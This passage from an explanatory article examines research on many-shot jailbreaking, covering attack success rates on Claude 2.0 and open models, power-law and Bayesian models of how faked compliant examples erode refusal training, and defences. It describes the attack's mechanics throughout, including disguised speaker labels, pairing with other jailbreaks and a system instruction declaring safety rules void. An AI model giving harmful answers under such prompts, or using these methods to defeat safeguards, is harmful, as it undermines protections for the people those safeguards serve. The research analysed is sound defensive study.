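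The paper gives no error bars. The team argued that a consistent trend across several datasets mattered more than a precise figure for any one of them. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each one probably comes from 256 responses, which would give a margin of error of up to six percentage points. That is far too small to explain the overall rise, but the gap between deception and discrimination at 205 examples could be chance. The team used the same final requests at every prompt length, so the rises down each column aren't caused by a change in the questions.

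The other sets needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, it gave the harmful answer nearly every time once the prompt had more than 128 examples. These sets presumably needed fewer examples because developers train their models harder against helping with crimes than against rudeness, though the study didn't test this.

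Anil and colleagues slightly oversimplify these results when they say that the attack doesn't work at all with five examples and works consistently with 256. Insults were already common with eight examples, and Claude 2.0 still refused between 27% and 61% of malicious requests with 205.

### Models from other developers

The team compared models from different developers on the psychopathy questions only. It tested Claude 2.0, two OpenAI models (a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo), Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. All five gave the psychopathic answer almost every time with around 128 examples, although Llama 2's short context window limited how many examples it could take.

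Four companies had trained these models separately, so the weakness was clearly not peculiar to Anthropic's methods. But answering yes to a question about remorse is very different from providing a working plan for fraud, and the study's evidence on harmful instructions comes only from Claude 2.0. Other models may well have been easier to attack, since Claude 2.0 was among the most resistant models on the HarmBench collection, and Wei and colleagues had already jailbroken GPT-4 with far fewer examples.

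All five models date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so the percentages are best read as a record of how those models behaved. Some later models resisted attacks much better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before they answer, succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse requests.

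### A second test on HarmBench

Part of the team wrote separate code and repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with HarmBench's 200 standard requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. Among the earlier attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on Claude 2.0, the most successful was PAIR, at 2%, and handwritten jailbreaks never worked.

GPT-4 judged the responses in this test, and it agreed with HarmBench's labels on 91% of about 200,000 sample responses. When the two disagreed, HarmBench had usually labeled the response harmful and GPT-4 had not. After reading many of these cases, the team thought HarmBench was more often wrong. PAIR's 2% comes from HarmBench's more lenient standard for success, so the difference between the judges doesn't explain many-shot jailbreaking's lead.

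Examples from the same category as the final request made the attack more successful, mainly when the prompt contained few of them. Success rates also varied between categories, but Anil and colleagues warn that a low rate doesn't necessarily show resistance. The categories with the lowest rates had the fewest requests in HarmBench, so they supplied the fewest examples for the prompts.

The team calls this an unofficial replication. Using a second codebase and a public set of requests reduces the risk that the result came from a programming error or a lucky choice of questions. It is weaker evidence than a replication by outsiders because the same group planned both tests.

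### The power-law curve

Success rates on the malicious use cases stay near zero up to eight examples and then seem to rise suddenly. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) shows that the harmful answers were becoming more probable all along. It also takes little compute to measure at many prompt lengths. In a prompt with 128 examples, each invented answer follows all the exchanges before it, so running the model once over the prompt gives an NLL for every number of examples from 0 to 127.

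Anil and colleagues found that the average NLL of a harmful answer followed a power law:

NLL after *n* examples = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and the other three letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

*C* sets the starting height. With one example, *n*^(−α) equals 1 and the NLL is *C* + *K*, so a high *C* means the model is at first very unlikely to give the harmful answer.

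The exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples are added. Each doubling of *n* divides the part of the NLL above *K* by 2^α. If α were zero, adding examples would not change the NLL.

*K* is a floor. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the NLL approaches *K* without ever falling below it.

If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(NLL) = log *C* − α log *n*

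which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. This is why the paper calls α the slope and describes *C* as an offset, or intercept. If *K* is above zero, the line bends and flattens out.

Suppose that *C* is 9.2 and α is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves the first term. The table shows the results without a floor and with a floor of 2.3.

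| Examples | NLL if *K* = 0 | Probability of the harmful answer | NLL if *K* = 2.3 | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1% | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 2.3 | 10% | 4.6 | 1% |
| 64 | 1.15 | 32% | 3.45 | 3.2% |
| 256 | 0.58 | 56% | 2.88 | 5.6% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 2.3 | 10% |

Without a floor, enough examples can bring the probability of the harmful answer as close to 100% as the attacker likes, but a floor of 2.3 keeps it from ever passing 10%. In either case, the early examples raise the probability by the largest factor. Going from one example to four multiplies it by 100, while going from 64 to 256 less than doubles it.

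Before anyone can run an attack, a developer can also use the formula to estimate how long it would have to be. With these values and no floor, the harmful answer reaches a 50% chance after about 180 examples. If further training doubled *C*, the attacker would need four times as many, or roughly 700. That would have protected a model with a short context window, but an attacker could still fit 700 examples into a window that holds thousands of exchanges.

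A high *K* is not always a sign of safety, because the NLL of a long answer depends on its exact wording. On the malicious use cases, the plotted NLLs stay between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 examples. Much of that must reflect word choice, which examples can narrow down but not settle completely.

### How good is the fit?

The lines for all five models became straight once the prompts had enough examples, but the simple formula was less accurate for the shortest prompts. The team also tried a version with a fourth constant, which levels off at both ends and fitted the shortest prompts better. They acknowledged that the improvement might come from just having another constant to adjust, which makes almost any curve fit better.

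Other formulas fit the data about as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas, including one derived from a theory of how models weigh evidence, on seven models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. Most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant.

The general shape therefore has better support than the exact equation. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) repeated the measurement on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and also found a power law. Predictions far beyond the tested lengths are riskier, because formulas that agree up to a few hundred examples can disagree at several thousand.

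### Harmless tasks follow similar curves

Anil and colleagues ran the same measurement on six sets of harmless questions covering logic, general knowledge and common sense. They used the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, and the NLL of the right answers also followed power laws.

The similarity suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful material. If so, a developer can't easily block the attack without damaging a skill that customers use every day. Anil and colleagues call the matching curves "some evidence" for this view, which seems about right because power laws are common and different processes can easily produce curves of the same shape.

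The researchers also showed mathematically how a power law could arise. In their simplified model, one component of the network averages a signal from each example, and everything after it depends only on that average. The average becomes less noisy as the number of examples, *n*, grows, much as the average of repeated dice rolls settles near 3.5. The individual errors tend to cancel, leaving an effect proportional to the variance of the average, which shrinks as 1/*n*. The gap between the expected success rate and its final value therefore also shrinks as 1/*n*, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

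This derivation applies whether or not the examples are harmful, so it fits the idea of a shared mechanism. The team didn't test whether real models work this way. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still says that the earlier studies established the vulnerability but didn't explain it.

### Larger models needed fewer examples

To isolate the effect of size, the team attacked five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled only from "tiny" to "huge". Larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their curves had higher exponents.

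With a higher exponent, an attack needs far fewer examples. In the invented example with no floor, the harmful answer reaches a probability of 10% after 16 examples if the exponent is 0.5, and after 256 if it is 0.25. Anil and colleagues found the higher exponents of larger models particularly concerning, because those models could also do the most harm.

The pattern did not hold on every task. The team studied how model size and the number of examples combine in an older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, using two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and the maths problems of GSM8K. A formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted the results of both tests well. The larger models did better overall on these tests but did not learn faster from the examples. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

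The Claude 2.0 comparison covered models that had the same kind of training and differed mainly in size, so it doesn't show that today's much larger models are easier to jailbreak. Developers have since changed their safety training as well as the size of their models, and the two changes could have opposite effects.

### Examples on a different topic

The team tested how well compliance carries over to a new subject by keeping the final requests in the deception category and changing the examples. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

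For the other categories, the attack was usually weaker when the examples left out the target category, but success rates still rose as the prompt grew. Anil and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might be a "universal" jailbreak that works for any request.

Testing four broad categories on one model gives that idea only weak support. The same helpful-only model generated the material for all four, so examples on different topics probably still resembled each other in style and layout. The experiment also didn't separately test requests for specialist knowledge, such as the biological weapons case that motivated it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* later found no consistent advantage from mixing topics.

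### Changed labels

To disguise the user and assistant labels on the insult questions, the team swapped them, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the height of the curve but had little effect on its slope. They seemed to make the attack slightly more effective, possibly because refusal training had used the standard labels and carried over less well to unfamiliar ones.

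Another experiment tested how a model handles unfamiliar labels for the user and assistant. The researchers first recorded the model's internal activity at the user and assistant tags in 1,000 conversations and calculated the average difference between the two. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Within a few exchanges, the activity at "banana" came to resemble the activity at a user tag, and the activity at "orange" came to resemble the activity at an assistant tag. This happened even when the conversation opened with an assistant message, which would not normally occur.

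The model had evidently worked out from the prompt which word marked which speaker. The experiment used ordinary conversations, so it helps explain how a disguised attack could work but didn't test one. It also suggests that a filter for particular labels would be easy to get around.

### Combined attacks

Adding another jailbreak to the examples could make the attack work with a shorter prompt. One method pushes the model to begin its answer by agreeing, so that its training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe. On requests about regulated goods, adding this method raised the probability of a harmful answer at every prompt length. On HarmBench, combining the attack with other jailbreaks raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

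Optimised Greedy Coordinate Gradient strings were less reliable. They greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt had no examples, but increased it much less when the prompt was long. Anil and colleagues suspected that such a string works best at the position it was optimised for, and that each added example moves it away from there. The effect of a string they optimised within a ten-example prompt depended less on the number of examples, which fits this explanation.

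The curve alone is therefore an incomplete guide to risk. A developer might calculate that an attack needs more examples than the context window can hold, but an attacker could reduce that number with a second technique.

### Disclosure and publication

Anthropic announced the attack and released the paper on 2 April 2024. Anil and colleagues had already met with many other developers of language models to present the attack and what they knew about defences, and had shared the details in confidence with academic researchers. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

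Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for publishing the attack. They hoped wider knowledge of it would lead to a fix sooner, and they wanted AI companies to get used to telling each other about such weaknesses. They also thought someone else would soon discover the attack, if nobody had already. Lastly, they judged the models of the time didn't yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

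The expectation that others would find the attack was well founded, and secrecy probably wouldn't have lasted long. Wei and colleagues had published a short version of the attack six months earlier, and anyone with access to a longer context window could have tried adding more examples. The judgement about catastrophic risk applied to the models of early 2024 and wouldn't automatically justify publishing a new jailbreak for a more capable model.

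Anil and colleagues acknowledged that publishing the method was risky because malicious users could easily adopt it. Companies can often repair flaws in ordinary software before the public hears about them, but no complete repair existed for this one. Anthropic had put some protections in place and was still working on others when it published. The team thought the benefits outweighed the risk, partly because few organisations were yet using language models in fields such as defence and healthcare.

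Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments exactly, because the code, most of the data and several of the models belong to Anthropic. But the method is simple enough to rebuild on open models, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* did with Llama 3.1.

Anil and colleagues concluded that longer context windows, which had looked like a harmless improvement, gave attackers a method that developers hadn't anticipated. They recommended that developers have one team try to break even minor updates before release while another works to keep them safe.

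## Why do examples outweigh refusal training?

The most developed explanation is that a model continues a prompt as if it were inferring what kind of assistant wrote the earlier replies. Its training text includes speakers who help with harmful requests and speakers who refuse, and the model can imitate both. Refusal training makes the compliant kind very unlikely at the start of a conversation, but each example of compliance makes it more likely, and an attacker can keep adding examples until the context window is full.

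This is the same Bayesian reasoning as in the example of the rhyming assistant. The probability before any examples is the prior, and the updated probability is the posterior. If all the examples are equally informative, then

posterior odds = prior odds × *r*ⁿ

where *n* is the number of examples and *r* is how many times more likely each one is to come from a compliant assistant than from a refusing one. For the rhyming assistant, *r* was 100, and four examples were enough to overcome odds of a million to one. Claude 2.0 still refused most malicious requests after 32 harmful examples. If the Bayesian account is right, each harmful example must be much weaker evidence than a rhyme, or the prior must be far lower.

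*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to show, within its mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it would therefore leave the model open to attack. Wei and colleagues, who cite this result, calculated how many examples would be enough.

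### The theorem

Wei and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of two modes:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P_H and P_S are the probability distributions of text in the harmful and safe modes, and λ is the prior weight of the harmful mode. Safety training pushes λ towards zero, but the team doubts that λ can reach zero, because language is complex and the training data contain toxic text.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is that both modes give the same probability to each of the user's requests, so only the assistant's replies count as evidence. The second is that, within either mode, earlier conversation has no effect on the reply to the current request, so examples can only shift the balance between the modes. The third is that the harmful mode's most likely reply to any harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable in that mode as in the safe one, where Δ is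 a positive number representing the minimum evidence that each example provides.

The proof compares the probability of the whole prompt in the two modes. The first two assumptions cancel everything except the assistant's replies. Each reply favours the harmful mode by at least e^Δ, so *k* examples together favour it by at least e^(kΔ). The team scores the harmfulness of every response from 0 to 1 and shows that the model's average score falls short of the harmful mode's by at most (2/λ)e^(−kΔ). To bring this gap down to a chosen value, ε, it is enough to have

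*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

Suppose that Δ is 0.05, so each example raises the odds of the harmful mode by about 5%, and that the attacker will accept a gap of 0.1. If λ is 0.001, the three logarithms add up to 9.90, and dividing by 0.05 gives 198.1, so 199 examples are enough. If λ is 0.000001, 337 are enough. Each thousandfold drop in the likelihood of the harmful mode adds only about 138 examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of λ.

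The table shows the probability of the harmful mode in each case if every example provides exactly this much evidence.

| Examples | Starting from λ = 0.001 | Starting from λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 150 | 64% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 250 | 99.6% | 21% |
| 300 | 99.97% | 77% |
| 350 | over 99.99% | 98% |

Both columns follow the same S-shaped curve, with the second about 138 examples behind. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may be enough. In the first column, the harmful mode already passes 90% at 183 examples.

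Reducing the evidence in each example helps much more than lowering the prior. If Δ fell from 0.05 to 0.005 with λ still at 0.001, the attacker would need 1,981 examples instead of 199. The ideal defence would make Δ zero, so that no number of examples would work. Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to do this. Anil and colleagues found that it made harmful answers less likely at the start but left the exponent of the power law about the same.

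The theorem also covers examples in which the assistant refuses. These count as evidence for the safe mode. If a refusal is as informative as a compliant reply, it cancels one harmful example.

### Does each example count equally?

In Wei and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 on AdvBench, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 84 between five and ten examples, about 4.4 between ten and 15, and only about 1.1 between 15 and 20. Equally informative examples would multiply the odds by the same amount at each step, so these results don't look like a steady accumulation of evidence.

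This doesn't refute the theorem, which only sets a minimum for the evidence in each example. Success rates also combine requests that are easier and harder to jailbreak, and the easier ones succeed with fewer examples, which would flatten the later part of the curve. But the pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that the tenth example gives a model less new information than the first because it mostly repeats what the model could already infer.

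The answer matters to developers because stronger refusal training, which lowers the prior, helps much more if the power law is right. In the earlier invented example of a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, making the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely at the start raised the number of examples needed from about 180 to about 700. A second reduction of the same size would raise it to about 1,600. Under the theorem, with Δ at 0.05, each reduction adds only about 184 examples.

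### A law to fit to real curves

Arora and colleagues used the same Bayesian reasoning to derive a formula that they could fit to measurements. They imagine a model that chooses among several tasks, each with a prior, and that assigns every possible example a probability under each task. They also assume that all the examples in a prompt are effectively identical. With two tasks, the probability of another example of the same kind after *n* examples is

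p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior of the task in the examples, and P₊ is the probability of such an example under that task. ρ₋ and P₋ are the corresponding values for the alternative. *K* measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The team added it because real examples vary in length and in how informative they are.

When ρ₊ is small and there are few examples, the alternative dominates, so the result is close to P₋. With enough examples, the result approaches P₊. The evidence per example is *K* ln(P₊/P₋), which corresponds to Δ in the theorem.

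The formula separates three ways refusal training could work. Lowering ρ₊ would only delay the attack. Lowering *K* would slow it at every stage. Lowering P₊ would cap its success, because the harmful text would stay improbable even if the prompt left no doubt about the task. Researchers can estimate which of these quantities changed by fitting the formula to a model before and after training.

### Toy models

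Arora and colleagues first tried this on small models whose training they controlled completely. They used text from GINC, an artificial language of 50 symbols that earlier researchers designed to study in-context learning. Five random processes generate the text, and a model has to infer from the prompt which one produced it. The team trained models of one to 16 layers, the largest with 114 million parameters, on equal amounts of text from each process.

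The one-layer and two-layer models didn't learn from examples in the prompt. For the other models, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matched the training data. This supports interpreting the formula's priors as actual priors, at least in this simple setting.

The team also fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9% of the mean value, compared with 6.2% for the plain power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for the power law with an extra constant. But when the team used the first 10% of each curve, the plain power law was more accurate than the Bayesian law for the three largest models.

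To imitate refusal training, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five processes and tried to bring back the other four with examples. A little fine-tuning greatly changed the priors but barely changed what the models had learned about each process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift their priors. Unwanted behaviour might therefore be easier to revive in a large model that received only as much fine-tuning as a small one.

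A second training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gave a different result. DPO shows the model pairs of texts and trains it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. It changed the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the one it was meant to favour, and all four formulas fitted worse as training continued. So whether training changes only the prior seems to depend on the method. The damage to the models' knowledge of the favoured process also suggests that deeper changes can have unwanted effects.

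### Seven instruction-tuned models

The team then tested seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. All seven had gone through instruction tuning, the stage after pretraining that includes refusal training. The datasets were two sets of reasoning questions, three sets of personality questions and a new collection based on HarmBench requests. For each model and dataset, the researchers built 50 prompts with as many examples as would fit.

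Arora and colleagues had an uncensored model write the harmful answers for the new collection, and they made every answer begin with the words "Here is how". They measured only the probability of those opening words, without sampling complete answers or using a judge. This takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the probability of useful harmful instructions, because a model could open this way and then refuse, or comply in different words.

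The prompts were also short for a study of many-shot attacks. The researchers capped them at between 4,000 and 8,192 tokens and dropped the last tenth of each curve because many models performed worse there. If each exchange takes 256 tokens, fewer than 30 harmful examples fit, although many more yes-or-no questions would.

For all seven models, all four formulas were least accurate on the harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was 35% of the mean probability on the HarmBench collection and less than 2% on each set of personality questions. On one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, its error on the harmful requests was larger than the mean. Some of this is because the error is divided by the mean, which makes a small miss look large when the mean is very small. Still, the evidence for the law comes mainly from personality questions and is weakest for harmful requests,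 which matter most.

### What instruction tuning changed in Llama 3.1 8B

The most direct test compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to the fitted law, instruction tuning lowered the prior for the HarmBench answers and for all three harmful personalities. But the posterior still rose as the team added examples, until the harmful task dominated. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks" and leaves the model's knowledge of those tasks intact. They suggest that developers may use too little computing power for instruction tuning, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior.

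The fitted values in the paper's appendix don't quite support "merely". On the HarmBench collection, P₊ fell from 0.85 to 0.39, so the tuned model was less than half as likely to produce the harmful opening even when the task was no longer in doubt. *K* also more than doubled. On the personality questions, P₊ instead rose from between 0.53 and 0.63 to at least 0.98, and *K* fell by more than half.

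A lower P₊ on the harmful requests could be a safety gain, because it limits how much examples can change the model's behavior, or the tuned model may just tend to open its answers with other words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only one opening. The safest conclusion is that instruction tuning lowered the prior without stopping the attack, and that it probably changed other things too.

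### A good fit doesn't show that models are Bayesian

Arora and colleagues say only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave. They don't claim that the models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about as well. They add that earlier proofs relied on toy models far simpler than natural language.

The averaging model of Anil and colleagues offers an alternative that produces a power law without weighing hypotheses. Arora and colleagues object that it can't be the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a plain power law does. But most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant, which weakens the objection.

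Very long prompts might show whether the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, as in the theorem, or follows a power law. In the theorem, cutting the gap from 10% to 1% takes only another 46 examples when Δ is 0.05. If the gap follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same cut requires multiplying the total number of examples by a hundred. However, averaging over requests that respond at different speeds could hide the difference, because the average of many exponential curves can look like a power law.

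The assumption of two cleanly separable modes also looks wrong. If there were a single harmful mode, compliance on any harmful subject should be good evidence for it. Yet examples of discrimination alone failed to jailbreak Claude 2.0 on requests about deception. A Bayesian could reply that there are many modes, including an assistant that helps only with discrimination, and that varied examples rule out the narrow ones. This is plausible, and the general version of Arora and colleagues' law allows for any number of tasks. But a theory is hard to refute if modes can be added to fit each new result. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports that harmless filler also weakened refusals, which is harder to explain because filler is no evidence of a compliant assistant.

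### Changing the prior from inside the model

A more demanding test is to change the prior directly and see whether the curve moves as the theory predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* using steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The pattern is the average difference between the model's activity on two contrasting sets of prompts.

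The team's formula gives the log odds that the model shows a target personality:

log odds = *am* + *b* + γN^β

*N* is the number of examples, *b* is the log of the prior odds, and *m* is the strength of the steering. The constants *a* and γ scale the effects of the steering and the examples, respectively. If β were 1, every example would add the same amount, as in the simplest version of the Bayesian account. To match the power laws in earlier studies, the team set β below 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

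When β is 0.5, doubling the prior's distance from even odds quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the tipping point, where the target personality becomes more likely than not. The power law with an exponent of 0.5 gave a similar result. Because each added example provides less evidence than the last, much of the conflict between the two approaches disappears, and a lower prior is more valuable than Wei and colleagues' theorem suggests.

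In the main experiments, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five personalities, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Steering towards a personality moved the S-shaped curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away moved it to the right. The predicted tipping points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

This is better evidence than another well-fitting curve because the researchers intervened on one part of the formula, and the behaviour changed roughly as the formula implies. They also tested the formula at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, although the fit included results at other strengths. They didn't test whether the formula could predict the effect of a long prompt from that of a short one.

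Bigelow and colleagues tested only behaviours that a model either shows or doesn't, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They leave larger models and less clear-cut behaviours to future work. None of their experiments included requests for harmful instructions. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

### Examples as temporary training

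*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes that processing harmful examples in a prompt changes the model's internal activity much as fine-tuning on them would, except that the effect lasts only while the prompt is in context.

To look for this effect, the researchers put different numbers of harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of the request. They plotted the results on a map that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily toward the harmless prompts with two, four and eight examples, and with 16 it lay entirely on the harmless side.

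The drift fits the idea of temporary training, but the mathematical argument is weaker than the paper suggests. It defines the changed activity as the result of a small training step on the examples, so it assumes much of what it is meant to prove. The formula also averages over the examples, so as written it doesn't explain why 200 examples would move the activity much further than 20, unless the step also grows.

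The two explanations may also be compatible. Bayesian reasoning describes how the output should change as evidence builds up, and temporary training could be the process inside the model that causes this change. Bigelow and colleagues would also expect a steady drift in the model's internal activity, since they treat the odds of a personality as a position along a direction in that activity.

The two accounts differ on whether the model still registers the request as harmful. In the Bayesian account, it can do so while continuing the role of an assistant that is willing to answer. The drift seems to show that the request stops registering as harmful. But models normally refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a map built from the two kinds of prompt could be tracking whether the model is about to refuse rather than whether the prompt is harmful. Researchers would have to measure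 the two separately to find out which one the examples change.

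## Have later studies reproduced the effect on other models?

Researchers have since reproduced many-shot jailbreaking on several open models. There is less evidence on commercial models, but the attack seems to work much less well on them. The most detailed follow-up study also found long ranges of example counts over which adding examples made a prompt less successful, a pattern that Anil and colleagues did not report for Claude 2.0.

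### A larger test on open models

That follow-up, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested six open models in its main experiments: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion. Its appendices cover two smaller models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The longest prompts were 128,000 tokens, nearly twice the length of the longest in the 2024 study, and held 512 examples of about 250 tokens each.

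The researchers first discarded any test request that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o would answer without an attack, which left 50 clearly harmful ones. A success rate based on 50 requests has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. They repeated each test with the examples in five different orders, and the results usually changed little. But every repeat used the same 50 requests, so the repeats don't reduce the margin of error.

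GPT-4o, which had matched the correct labels on 96% of 500 sample answers, judged the responses. It was told that the requests were almost always harmful and that a model that agreed to one had probably given a harmful response. The success rates therefore measure the models' willingness to answer more than the usefulness of their answers.

### Three phases

Success rates peaked when prompts were between 512 and 1,024 tokens long and held only a few examples. As the prompts grew longer, success rates fell, often to zero, and on some models they rose again near the maximum length.

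The pattern depended heavily on the instruction at the start of the prompt. The table shows success rates with harmful examples on two of the models under two instructions. The ordinary one tells the model to be a helpful chatbot, and the malicious one tells it that its safety rules no longer apply.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, malicious instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B, malicious instruction |
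|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 47% | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 0% | 49% | 0% | 6% |
| 4 | 0% | 34% | 0% | 9% |
| 8 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| 128 | 6% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 256 | 4% | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| 512 | 78% | 85% | 92% | 87% |

With the ordinary instruction, both models refused nearly everything up to 256 examples and answered most requests at 512. This reproduces the 2024 effect without a malicious instruction, although the rise came much later and far more abruptly than on Claude 2.0.

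Not every model showed the late rise. With 512 examples and the ordinary instruction, the success rate was 22% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 4% on Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B refused every request.

The early peak seems to come mostly from the malicious instruction. A second malicious instruction worked on Qwen 2.5 7B 97% of the time with no examples, and adding 64 harmful examples cut the rate to zero. The examples may have weakened the instruction's influence by pushing it further from the final request, or they may have made the danger more obvious. Either way, the first two phases are better evidence of how examples interact with another jailbreak than of how many-shot jailbreaking itself works.

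On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 14% with no examples to 46% with four, then stayed between 21% and 38% up to 512 examples. The paper describes this as a similar pattern, but there was no clear late rise. Gemini's context window held a million tokens, so 512 examples filled only about an eighth of it. If the late rise depends on approaching a model's own limit, the test used too few examples to show it.

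### Does this contradict the steady rise?

The two studies disagree less than it appears from their graphs. Much of the steady trend in the 2024 study was in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* also measured the NLL on Llama 3.1 8B. It fell consistently with more examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero.

The researchers took this mismatch as a reason to distrust the NLL. It does show that a falling NLL can't be used to predict whether an attack will succeed. But they also set the temperature to zero, so a harmful answer could become thousands of times more likely and still never appear, as long as a refusal remained more likely. Once the harmful answer becomes the more likely one, the success rate can jump from near 0% to near 100%.

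Temperature could therefore explain why the late rise was so sudden, but it can't explain why success rates fell in the middle phase. The interaction with the malicious instruction is a more plausible explanation for that fall.

### Length against number

To test whether prompt length matters more than the number of examples, the researchers filled prompts with examples of about 1,000, 250 or 64 tokens each. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B with the malicious instruction. The number of examples is in brackets.

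| Approximate prompt length in tokens | Long examples | Medium examples | Short examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 64,000 | 3% (64) | 4% (256) | 31% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

At the maximum prompt length, the number of examples hardly mattered. A prompt with 128 long examples did at least as well as one with 2,048 short ones, while 128 medium examples, which filled only a quarter of that length, almost never worked. The paper concludes that prompt length is the main factor.

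The results for shorter prompts don't fit this conclusion well. At 8,000 tokens, the success rate was 68% with short examples and 2% with medium ones. Prompt length was decisive on this model only near the limit.

### Harmful, harmless and meaningless examples

The paper also found that ordinary questions and answers, or meaningless placeholder text, often weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as harmful examples did. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered 4% of the harmful requests after harmful examples, 90% after harmless ones and 61% after meaningless ones.

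The researchers infer that a long prompt gives models "a general tendency to generate responses regardless of content type". If they are right, pattern-matching on harmful behaviour only partly explains the attack, and a filter that looks for harmful examples would miss some dangerous prompts.

The detailed results are less clear than this summary. With 512 examples on Llama 3.1 70B, harmful examples succeeded 85% of the time and harmless ones 33%, although the paper states that harmless examples beat harmful ones on Llama models at every length. When the researchers filled the same amount of space with continuous prose, published essays succeeded 15% of the time and placeholder text 95%, so content evidently made a large difference even when length did not change.

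The content of the examples also affected the results on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack succeeded 31% of the time after 512 different harmful examples, but only 3% of the time when the prompt repeated a single harmless example 512 times.

The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite of the finished Llama models. Harmful examples made it more likely to give harmful answers and harmless ones did not, as the pattern-continuation account predicts. The paper describes the result with harmless examples as a robust defence, but a model with no refusal training more likely wrote something irrelevant than resisted the request.

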